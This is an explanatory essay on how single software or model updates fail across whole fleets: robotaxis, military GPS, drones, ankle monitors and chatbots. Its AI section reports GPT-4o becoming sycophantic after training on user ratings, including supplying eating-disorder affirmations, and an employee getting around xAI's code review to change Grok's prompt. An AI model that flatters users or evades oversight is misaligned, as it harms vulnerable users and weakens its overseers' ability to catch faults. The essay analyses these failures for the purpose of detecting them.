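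To prevent a repeat, Waymo announced fleet-wide updates that give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests the cars send to remote staff, but it also makes every car less cautious in the same situation. If the updated software misjudged when to go, the whole fleet would make the same mistake at the next power cut.

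### A rule that is safe for one car and blocks a city

Self-driving cars generally stop if they are unsure what to do, Philip Koopman, an expert on their safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025). This is an example of what engineers call a minimal-risk strategy, in which a car that cannot continue normally puts itself into the least dangerous state it can reach. In the simplest version, it stops in its lane and calls for help.

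Stopping is usually sensible when a single driverless car cannot determine how to proceed in ordinary conditions. A stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over, other drivers can go around it, and a helper or recovery crew is free to attend to it. Designers can test this behaviour on a track and find that it reduces risk.

A rule that makes a driverless taxi stop in the road is safe only while the other cars keep moving. One stopped taxi on a three-lane road leaves two lanes open, but if three follow the rule and stop side by side, they block the road, and an ambulance may not get through. Their passengers all call the same hotline at once, and the recovery crews have to drive through the jam that the taxis created.

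Testing cars one at a time can't reveal this, since no individual car does anything wrong. Engineers would have to simulate the whole fleet losing a shared link, on real roads with realistic traffic, and measure how many lanes stayed open and how long the last passenger waited. They would also need to include the people in the system, such as support staff, who may be able to handle five stranded cars but not 100.

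Rules for rescuing stopped cars are also hard to meet when many cars stop together. Shanghai's measures, in force since October 30, 2026, require operators to send staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). They also let one remote safety officer supervise up to three cars, with approval. An operator can plan for this if cars break down separately. If 100 stopped across a city at once, it might need dozens of crews within 15 minutes, and each remote officer could have three emergencies to handle.

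### China's rule on coping without remote help

China has since changed its national standard, in part to deal with cars that lose outside help. Ifeng reports that the draft officials completed on June 16, 2026, directly addressed unstable communications and failed remote assistance. In those conditions, the car's own system would have to respond reasonably and could not leave the problem to a remote helper. Work on the standard began before the Wuhan failure, so not all of it is a response to Baidu.

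That draft has become a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026. Officials issued it on July 30, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers cars and trucks with Level 3 systems, which still need a driver ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't (Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026)). TechNode confirms that the final text includes remote assistance requirements.

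Sun Hang, one of the drafters, said in an interview with Tang (2026) for *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* that the new goal for emergency stops is for a Level 4 vehicle to move to a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic, and stop there. A taxi that halts in the middle of a ring road would not meet that goal.

This goal is suitable when a car loses its network connection. If its cameras, brakes and steering still work, it can probably drive a few hundred metres to a side street without outside help. The goal is harder to meet when the car itself has a fault. A Volvo with no brakes or a Tesla that misjudges other vehicles' speeds might do more harm by looking for a parking place than by stopping immediately. The car therefore needs to distinguish a lost connection from a fault of its own, and a bad update could damage the software that does this.

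Keeping each car more independent has other drawbacks. Each car needs enough computing power, maps and instructions on board to finish the manoeuvre alone, and the maker has to keep all of that up to date. Too many cars could also head for the same safe places. If 100 taxis on an elevated road all headed for one exit, they might move the jam there, so an operator might need to give different cars different fallback routes in advance.

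A police force or army would have to make the same choice for its robots. Military equipment that relies on a shared signal, such as satellite navigation, can also fail all at once. A hundred patrol robots that halted together could block station entrances, bridges or the gates of a base. People trying to leave a dangerous area might find their way blocked by robots that no one could contact.

Letting armed robots keep operating without contact would be much riskier than letting a taxi drive to the kerb. Designers could treat movement and force separately. A robot that lost its link could lock its weapon at once and then, if its own sensors still worked, move slowly out of the way. Moving aside would have kept most of the Wuhan taxis from blocking traffic, if a lost link was the cause, but locking the weapons wouldn't suit an air-defence battery under attack.

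## Failures across military and police equipment

Armies and police forces already own equipment that depends on shared software, and some of it has failed in many places at once. The largest documented military case began on January 11, 2010, when the US Air Force installed new software in the ground stations that control GPS satellites. Between 8,000 and 10,000 American GPS receivers then had trouble picking up the satellites, even though nobody had changed the receivers themselves.

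### The GPS update of January 2010

A GPS receiver calculates its position using signals from several satellites. Military receivers can use an encrypted signal called Y-code. The receivers that failed in 2010 contained a security component, the Selective Availability Anti-Spoofing Module (SAASM), which helps them reject forged signals.

The new ground software, version 5.5C, introduced a new message format. According to SpaceNews, some SAASM receivers then had trouble authenticating the messages, or confirming that they were genuine. HeraldNet's *GPS glitch hit some military systems in January* quoted an Air Force spokesman as saying the military had altered some bits in the signal that only military equipment uses. As with the antivirus program that removed a healthy part of Windows, a security check had trouble recognizing something legitimate.

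The affected receivers were two models from one manufacturer, Trimble, but they were inside at least 86 different weapon systems.

The Air Force first blamed a contractor's defective software and later called the problem one of compatibility, according to CBS News' *Glitch Shows How Much Military Relies on GPS*. The trade magazine GPS World initially blamed the update, then printed a correction saying the fault was in the receivers' original factory software. These accounts can be reconciled, because message formats often include spare bits for later use, and a receiver that handles those bits wrongly can work perfectly until the sender starts using them.

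If that is what happened, the fault may have been in the field for years. GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reported in 2010 that troops had received SAASM equipment in 2004 but could not use it fully until January 2010, because the matching ground software arrived 52 months late. Knight Capital's servers had similarly carried a dormant fault for seven years.

The Air Force tested its new software with several types of receiver but had no samples of the type that failed, according to the Associated Press' *Air Force* (2010). Trimble, which had those receivers, tested them against Air Force specifications before the update and found no problems, but it evidently lacked a faithful copy of the new signal. Only a test of Trimble's receivers with the new signal could have exposed the fault.

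### Finding the receivers

The Air Force could have rolled back the ground software, as GPS World pointed out at the time, or the manufacturer could have changed the software in thousands of receivers already in the field. The update was meant to support a new generation of satellites, which may be why the Air Force kept it and had the receivers repaired. The Air Force identified the cause and began installing a temporary fix in less than two weeks, but it was still distributing a permanent one after the first of the new satellites launched in May.

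Repair was slow partly because some users didn't know whether they had the affected receivers. The Air Force set up a crisis team to contact military users around the world, including in Iraq and Afghanistan, and ask. Some could not tell because another manufacturer had built the receiver into a larger box or put it somewhere inaccessible. The Air Force paid Trimble $900,000 under a no-bid contract to help find and fix the receivers.

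Accounts of the harm conflict. In a contract notice that SpaceNews found, the Air Force said the services had temporarily stopped using certain weapons, including the Navy's experimental X-47B jet drone and the Army's Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell. It said the grounded X-47B programme was losing almost $1 million a day, and warned that bad data from a faulty receiver could make an Excalibur round fall on friendly troops or civilians.

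Officials later gave a milder account, saying that no weapon already in service had been grounded and that Excalibur's problem had turned out to be a different one. A Navy spokeswoman said the X-47B programme had suffered no delays. Both versions deserve some suspicion. The notice was meant to justify an urgent contract without competition, which was a reason to stress the danger, while officials answering reporters had a reason to play it down. No one has reported any injuries from the fault.

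### Why about 99 percent of the receivers kept working

The US military had more than 800,000 GPS receivers in 2010, so the fault affected only about 1 percent of them. The rest received the same signal and handled the new messages correctly. If every receiver had been one of the two Trimble models, the update could have disrupted navigation across the whole military.

This variety of receiver designs arose largely from how the military bought equipment, with each service responsible for the receivers in its own weapons. GAO criticised this arrangement because it delayed new features, and wanted one official to oversee satellites, ground control and receivers together. That would probably have made testing easier without necessarily reducing the number of designs. But the Air Force was also planning a common module that several companies could build into their receivers, so a fault in the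 module could appear in equipment from all of them.

Using several types of robot can make a total failure from a bad update much less likely, but it doesn't reduce the average loss. Suppose an army has 1,000 robots of one type, and each update has a 2 percent chance of disabling them all. The average loss is 20 robots per update. If the army instead has ten types with 100 robots each, and each type independently has the same 2 percent chance, the average is still 20. The chance that at least one type fails rises to about 18 percent, but the chance that all ten fail together is practically zero. For a force that has to keep working, frequent small failures are usually better than a rare total one.

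It also has to test ten types instead of one. After the 2010 failure, the Air Force began collecting a more representative sample of receivers. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported that the sample would include many receivers for use before any future change to GPS.

Although just 1 percent of the receivers were faulty, a patrol whose only receiver was among them lost GPS entirely.

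### Twelve F-22s at the date line

In February 2007, a squadron of identical F-22 fighters set off from Hawaii for Japan on the type's first overseas deployment. About a third of the way through the flight, their satellite navigation and communications began to fail, according to Time. Twelve jets turned back and had to follow their refueling tankers.

The jets had reached the International Date Line, and their 1.7 million lines of code had no instructions for crossing it. A retired general quoted in iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* said the fuel systems had failed as well. iTnews suggested that the change in longitude, rather than the change of date, triggered the failure. Longitude switches there from 180 degrees west to 180 degrees east. In a program that stores west as a negative number, the aircraft's position would jump from about −180 to +180, as if it had flown around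 the world in an instant. The Air Force did not confirm this explanation.

This failure came from a gap in the existing software, not from an update, and the gap was harmless as long as the jets stayed on one side of the International Date Line. A staged rollout would have helped only if one of the early aircraft had flown across the Pacific, or if engineers had simulated the crossing on the ground.

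The tankers were a different type of aircraft with different electronics, so they could lead the jets home. A flight of armed drones with no tanker to follow and no pilots to look for one might have been lost at sea.

The update channel was useful here because it let Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, rush a software fix to Hawaii. According to Johnson's Air Force news release, *Raptors arrive at Kadena*, ten of the fighters landed in Japan on February 17 and 18, about a week after the failed attempt.

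### The Dutch ankle monitors

The closest police case comes from the Netherlands, where about 725 people were wearing electronic ankle bands in May 2019. Some were awaiting trial, and others were on conditional release from prison. The bands alert a control room if the wearer leaves home at the wrong time, enters a forbidden area or cuts the band off.

On May 9, a software update disrupted the flow of data to the control room, the responsible minister told parliament the next day (Dekker, 2019, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*). In a longer letter on June 11, the minister described five interruptions between April 30 and May 10, totaling about 25 hours (Tweede Kamer, 2019, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*). At the worst moments, the control room had lost sight of every wearer in the country.

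Nobody could say how long the failure would last, so the Dutch authorities put about 80 high-risk ankle monitor wearers in prison as a precaution. Several were terrorism suspects, according to a newspaper source quoted in DutchNews.nl's *IT failure disrupts electronic tagging, some wearers taken into custody* (2019). Police phoned less dangerous wearers to ask them to report to a station and made surprise visits to people under house arrest, according to TechSpot's *Buggy update crashes ankle monitors in the Netherlands*.

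An update caused the fault, which was in the shared system that carried or processed the bands' signals. Despite TechSpot's headline, the bands themselves probably did not crash. After each failure, officials analysed data that had arrived late, so at least some bands must have kept recording.

Officials know of one wearer who took advantage of the first interruption by sabotaging a band, and police made an arrest on May 2. Few of the other wearers seem to have noticed that nobody was monitoring them. The 80 people in prison, who were not at fault, therefore bore most of the known harm.

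The May failure was the third serious one that year. On January 31, about 675 wearers could not be monitored for about ten hours, and on April 11 about 150 could not be monitored for a similar total time. All three failures followed maintenance on the software or the mobile network. The minister concluded that routine maintenance seemed to be an essential part of the underlying problem and ordered an outside review.

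The Dutch authorities could fall back on officers, telephones and prison cells, and they had only 725 people to account for. A police force that had replaced many of its officers with machines might not have enough people left to make the visits.

### Starlink on the Ukrainian front

On July 24, 2025, Starlink, the satellite internet network run by the American company SpaceX, failed around the world for about two and a half hours. Ukraine's army uses thousands of Starlink terminals for communications and some drone operations. Robert Brovdi, who commands the country's drone forces, wrote that evening that "Starlink is down across the entire front", according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications*.

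Drone units delayed some missions and flew others without a video feed, as Polskie Radio's *Ukraine says Starlink outage crippled frontline comms for 2.5 hours* (2025) also reported. Crews used attack drones for reconnaissance. Ukraine has not published figures for any resulting losses, and an army at war would have good reason to withhold them.

A SpaceX vice president quoted in NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine’s battlefield comms* (2025) blamed the failure on internal software services that run the core of the network. According to a message to resellers reported by ISPreview (2025), a rare mix of factors caused the failure during an upgrade of SpaceX's ground computers. Those computers host the software that controls the satellite network, according to ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet traffic.

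The drone crews lost service apparently because a SpaceX update failed on a network that Ukraine's army shared with more than six million customers. An army that rents a civilian network doesn't normally decide when the owner upgrades it.

Drones that could finish a mission without a link would have kept working that night, though they would also be harder to recall if their own software were faulty.

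### American drone boats that stopped in tests

Starlink failed again in August 2025, this time during a US Navy test off California. About two dozen unmanned boats lost their connection and drifted for almost an hour, according to internal Navy documents described in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report. The boats stopped because a service they shared failed, which is also what happened to the driverless taxis in Wuhan if those lost their servers.

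An hour adrift that does little harm in a test could be fatal in battle. Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Reuters that the risk was still worth accepting because Starlink is cheap and available almost everywhere.

Starlink had also struggled in Navy tests in April 2025, when there was no global outage. It could not provide a solid connection when the Navy ran several boats and flying drones at once, because controlling them together used so much data. A test with one machine would not have shown this problem, or the overloading of Waymo's helpers in San Francisco.

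Another group of boats stopped in May 2025 for a different reason. More than a dozen running Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril, automatically went into idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation. The boats had rejected their inputs and become a potential hazard to other vessels, according to a passage from that investigation quoted in Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Crews took until nine the next morning to tow them to shore.

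These accounts don't explain why the boats rejected their inputs or mention whether anyone had recently updated Lattice. Anduril replied that it does "fail … a lot" and that the reported failures were a tiny fraction of thousands of tests. That is a fair point, since testing exists to find faults, but it doesn't explain why so many boats failed in the same way on the same night.

Two other accidents that summer each began with one boat. In June, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The Maritime Executive reported that someone had sent the towed boat a command by mistake. In July, a boat stopped unexpectedly, and another ran over its bow while operators were trying to diagnose the fault. A source quoted in Taiwan News blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats'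 own systems and the autonomy software. Neither was a fleet-wide failure, but the June accident shows the danger of a machine starting to move when people think it is idle.

| Case | What set it off | What stopped working | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-22 fighters, 2007 | Crossing the date line with untested code | Navigation and communications | 12 jets turned back |
| GPS receivers, 2010 | Update to the ground stations | Reception of the military signal | About 1 percent of receivers |
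| Dutch ankle bands, May 2019 | Update to the monitoring system | Data reaching the control room | All of about 725 wearers at worst |
| Starlink in Ukraine, July 2025 | Reported upgrade of SpaceX's ground computers | Communications and drone video | The entire front |
| Navy boats, May 2025 | Not public | Response to commands | More than a dozen boats |
| Navy boats, August 2025 | Starlink outage | Link to the operators | About two dozen boats |

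Updates triggered at least two of these six failures and probably a third, but all three updates went to central systems rather than to the machines in the field. A commander who refused every update to a fleet's own software would still have been exposed to these three failures. None of the six is a confirmed case of a faulty update sent to every unit of a force, and no weapon fired at the wrong target in any of them.

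### Jeffrey Ding's evidence against slow updates

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* gives strong reasons why armies should not respond to such failures by updating as little as possible. Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that many military accidents begin years earlier, in the way armed forces buy software. They typically use a waterfall process, in which officials fix the requirements first and contractors then design, build and test the system in sequence. Soldiers and sailors try it only near the end, when changing it has become slow and expensive.

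Ding's clearest example of a delayed update is from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot air-defence system in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that struck a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's software had a timing error that made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a patch, but they didn't give it priority because they doubted that crews would run the system long enough without a restart for the error to matter.

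Patriots were also involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, one shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, another locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. About a week later, a Patriot shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. These incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

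Training exercises had already shown that the Patriot had difficulty telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and a Pentagon task force later wrote that it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem. The Patriot incidents are closer to an automated force's worst case than any drifting boat, since several batteries shared a known weakness and went on firing after the first deaths. However, false missile tracks, created by radars operating close together, played a part in the F/A-18 case but not in the other two. Crews were also still making decisions at the batteries, although Ding notes that they relied too much on the automation.

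Ding's example of fast updating is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force flew out more than 120,000 people in 17 days. It scheduled the flights with a planning program from Kessel Run, the Air Force's software unit. The program began to have trouble loading when the number of flights grew beyond what it could handle, and the team made several fixes within 12 hours. Engineers tried each change in a separate digital copy first, while liaison officers told them what the planners needed. Kessel Run's former head said this would have been impossible if users had seen the software only after one big final release.

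Ding cautions that this example covers a single mission, and that a mistake would have had limited consequences, such as a plane taking off without a tanker to refuel it and having to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. He writes that continuous updating may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control. Kessel Run was also repairing one planning tool, not sending new code to thousands of weapons. The Patriot example is mixed because earlier upgrades to automate its engagements had made the system more complex.

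Still, an army that delays every update will leave known faults in its weapons, and people may die as a result. Ding's cases support writing and testing repairs quickly, with advice from the people who use the equipment. They don't rule out a staged rollout, which might add hours rather than weeks to an urgent repair like the Patriot patch.

### Failures that the public hears about late or never

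Most of these incidents became public through a leak, a contract notice or a question in parliament. According to IEEE Spectrum, GPS World published a short note about the receivers in late January 2010, and the story received little further coverage until spring. The contract notice with the details appeared on April 30 and was gone by May 3. The Air Force then declined to say how many weapons the fault had affected.

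The Air Force was similarly guarded about the F-22s. When FlightGlobal asked about the International Date Line soon after the flight, the Air Force cited operational security and confirmed only a software problem with navigation. The Navy boats' hour adrift became public eight months after it happened, when Reuters obtained internal documents.

Such secrecy is often reasonable, because an enemy could exploit knowledge of which receivers had failed or how to confuse a fighter's navigation. But it means outsiders cannot count the failures or calculate how often military updates go wrong. The true number of failures is probably higher than the public one, perhaps much higher.

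Official investigations can leave out the software's makers. Ding points out that military investigators usually come from operational units and may want to avoid blaming senior procurement officials. The Navy's 153-page report on the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that built the ship's combat system.

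Civilian oversight helped reveal the failures in the Netherlands. The minister told parliament about the May 2019 failure on his own initiative because it had lasted so long. He gave the figures for January, when almost every wearer had also become untrackable, only after members asked how often such failures happened.

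## AI model updates that changed behaviour for every user

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the AI model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT kept working, but it flattered people and encouraged bad ideas more than before. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days.

An update to an AI model can change what a machine tends to do while all its parts work normally. A security force that relied on such models could therefore have a fault that is much harder to see than a drifting drone boat or a GPS receiver that can't find its satellites.

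In ordinary software, a programmer writes each rule, such as Cloudflare's limit of 200 features, and other programmers can read it. A learned model is a large file of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's outputs score well. No line in the file specifies when to flatter a user or when to treat a pedestrian as a threat, so developers learn about a model's tendencies mostly by testing it. Cloudflare's bot detector and Tesla's vision system also used learned models, but training did not cause their failures.

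### How a new reward made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blaming too much emphasis on short-term feedback. On May 2 it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The software blogger Willison (2025) found the first account thin but compared the second to a good outage report, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug".

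To update GPT-4o, OpenAI trains it on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those with high scores. The score combines reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

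The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total score, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6. The scores from each signal are the same in both cases, but the change in weighting makes training favour the flattering answer.

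OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. The combined model also did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

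The small user trial resembled the first stage of a staged rollout, but it was a poor check on the update because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward had trained the model to attract. Similarly, CrowdStrike's validator contained the same error it was meant to catch.

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, some of whom asked it for advice about their health or private lives. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model could also fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

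By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's written instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release over worrying behaviour even when quantitative results are good.

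### The instructions that every copy of Grok read

OpenAI's Sunday repair worked without retraining because a chatbot's answers also depend on its system prompt, the ordinary-language instructions that the service puts before each user's message. The model calculates every word of its answer from all the text before it, including these instructions. Since every copy receives the same instructions, an operator can change every copy's behaviour by editing one file. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that editing the system prompt can change a model's behaviour quickly without a full update.

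A new system prompt is a configuration update, but its effects are unusually hard to predict. Engineers have to run the model to find out what an instruction like "be engaging" will do, whereas they can work out the effect of a speed limit of 20 beforehand.

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how much a few lines of a prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour. xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies publicly to people on the social network X. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, an employee changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic, according to a company statement reported by Newsday (2025). Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, sent it a photograph from a dog show, it replied about the same subject.

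xAI said the change was unauthorised and that the employee had got around its code review. That makes the edit itself deliberate, but its reach may have been an accident. Golbeck suspected that somebody had meant the response for certain conversations and made a mistake that triggered it far too often. The off-topic replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

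Less than two months later, Grok began posting antisemitic stereotypes and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to code that fed Grok its instructions accidentally added a set of old ones. Knight Capital's Power Peg had come back into use in much the same way, after nine years on the firm's servers.

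xAI removed lines one at a time to find which of them mattered. It blamed three, which encouraged Grok to be unafraid of offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". A reviewer could easily have approved the last two. But when a conversation already contained hateful posts, matching its tone meant adding more.

The fullest version of the company's statement, reposted in *Groks instructies*, adds that the underlying model had not changed and that xAI's other services using Grok models were unaffected. If so, the added text caused the change in behaviour. Staff noticed the posts on the morning of July 8 but did not disable Grok on X until 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later and about 16 hours after the update.

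Outsiders can't fully confirm this account. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed instead to an instruction that xAI had deliberately added the weekend before, telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on July 8. Both sets of instructions may have contributed, and the company had an obvious reason to prefer to blame forgotten code.

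xAI described an extensive series of tests for new versions of Grok, but it did not say whether the July 7 change had gone through them. In Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked whether testing before the May and July updates had given any warning.

Publishing the prompt helps outsiders but does not show them everything that shapes a model. After an earlier incident in February 2025, xAI removed instructions that had shielded Musk and Donald Trump from criticism, but Grok's answers about them stayed milder than before, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

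### An AI agent that got slightly worse in 2026

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software by reading and editing files and running commands. For about six weeks in March and April 2026, users complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic found three separate causes, none of which involved retraining the models, and described them in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

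On March 4, Anthropic reduced the agent's default amount of reasoning because long pauses had made the program look frozen. It based the decision on tests in which quality fell only slightly. Users disliked the change, and the company reversed it on April 7.

On March 26, engineers changed the program to cut computing costs when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. It was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later step. The agent kept editing files and running commands with less and less record of why it had started. It became forgetful and repetitive, and sometimes chose odd tools.

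This bug got past human and automated reviewers, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where employees might have seen it. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the agent to 25 words between actions and, usually, 100 in its final reply. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

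InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that people described very different symptoms because the changes reached different users at different times. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It now plans to test every prompt change more broadly and to have more staff use the exact version customers have.

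### Waymo's cars and the school buses

A change in driving behaviour has also spread through a fleet of robots, Waymo's driverless taxis. In the United States, drivers must generally wait when a school bus stops with red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's taxis slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo reported the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed that December. Its cars were designed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to get out of the way.

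The rule against blocking buses predated the update and had not caused this behaviour before. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method was a newly trained model. Either way, the cars' sensors, brakes and steering worked, and a changed prediction of what another vehicle would do was enough to cause the wrong decision.

All 3,067 vehicles in the recall had the fault. The first case Waymo knew of occurred on September 22, about a week after the release had spread widely. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often and traced the cause. They sent out a correction in stages between November 5 and November 17. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

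An Atlanta television station also broadcast a video of one car in September, and the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases, according to Michigan Public (2025). Outsiders like these can monitor taxis on public streets, but probably not military drones.

The correction did not end the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026 (NTSB). In one case the board described, a Waymo car stopped and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026).

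In November 2026, NHTSA began a formal review of whether the repair to 2,895 vehicles had been adequate (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). However, the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair. If the agency counted incidents over a much longer period afterwards, most could have come after the repair even if each car had become safer. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

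### Why a shift in judgement is hard to detect

Unlike a crash, which is obvious on a single computer, a shift in an AI model's judgement may be visible only in the totals from many decisions, each of which could look reasonable by itself.

| Update | New behaviour | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Off-topic political claims | Hours |
| Grok's instructions, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | About 16 hours |
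| Claude Code's word limits, 2026 | Slightly worse programming | 4 days |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery | About 5 days |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, 2026 | Forgetfulness | 15 days |
| Waymo's predictions, 2025 | Driving past some school buses | About 2 months |

The outrageous behaviour ended soonest, mainly because thousands of people could see it and object. Detecting a small change takes a lot of evidence. If an update cut an agent's task completion rate from 70 to 67 percent, engineers would need to test each version on nearly 3,800 different tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop with the usual statistical test. With only 100 tasks, luck could easily hide or reverse the difference.

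An armed force could face the same problem with lives at stake. For example, patrol robots might score everyone they meet from 0 to 1 and stop anyone above 0.90 as a possible threat. If a new model raised every score by 0.02, the robots would start stopping people whom the old model scored between 0.88 and 0.90. A check of the settings would find nothing wrong, because the threshold would still be 0.90.

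Suppose a model update raises the share of people that security robots stop from 1 percent to 1.2 percent. A robot that meets 50 people a day would make one extra stop every ten days, and an officer working beside it would have no reason to suspect a change. A fleet of 1,000 would make about 600 stops a day instead of 500. Chance alone would rarely move the daily total by more than about 45, so headquarters could notice the increase, but a football match or a warm weekend might cause one just as large.

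Headquarters could separate these explanations by running the old model on half the robots in the same districts at the same time. This would show only whether the new model stopped more people. To learn whether the extra stops were mistakes, somebody would have to investigate what those people had been doing.

A police commander might also like the change and see more stops as better vigilance, just as ChatGPT's users gave good ratings to a model that flattered them. The people whom the robots had wrongly stopped would probably not be asked to rate them, so training the next model on officers' ratings could lower the threshold for a stop even further.

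A shift that made the robots slightly less suspicious could be even harder to notice, because complaints would fall and headquarters might never learn about a threat that a robot had ignored.

### Why one update need not produce one identical act

A learned model's behaviour depends on its situation, so a bad update need not make every machine do the same thing at once. Every recalled Waymo car had the faulty software, but a car passed a school bus only when it judged that it was in the way. Prompts also have uneven effects. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports the newspaper's finding that xAI's updates by July 11, 2025 had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's test questions, while answers on social topics still leaned left.

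A slight change in the threat threshold would therefore probably cause scattered errors on different streets and days, rather than make 1,000 robots open fire together. Scharre's simple multiplication would greatly overstate the immediate damage. But scattered errors are also easier to dismiss as isolated, so the exposure time could be much longer.

Chatbots usually vary their answers, but Golbeck noticed that Grok's replies in May 2025 made nearly identical points whatever people asked. Robots whose responses normally differ could also act alike if they all met the same trigger. If a new model tended to mistake folded umbrellas for rifles, the fault might cause no trouble during a dry week and then affect every robot in the city on a wet afternoon.

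A tendency can also spread beyond the situation in which it began. From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of all mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. But during training, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy personality.

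OpenAI could easily measure the habit by searching for the word "goblin", but there would be no single word to search for if a robot had become slightly too suspicious.

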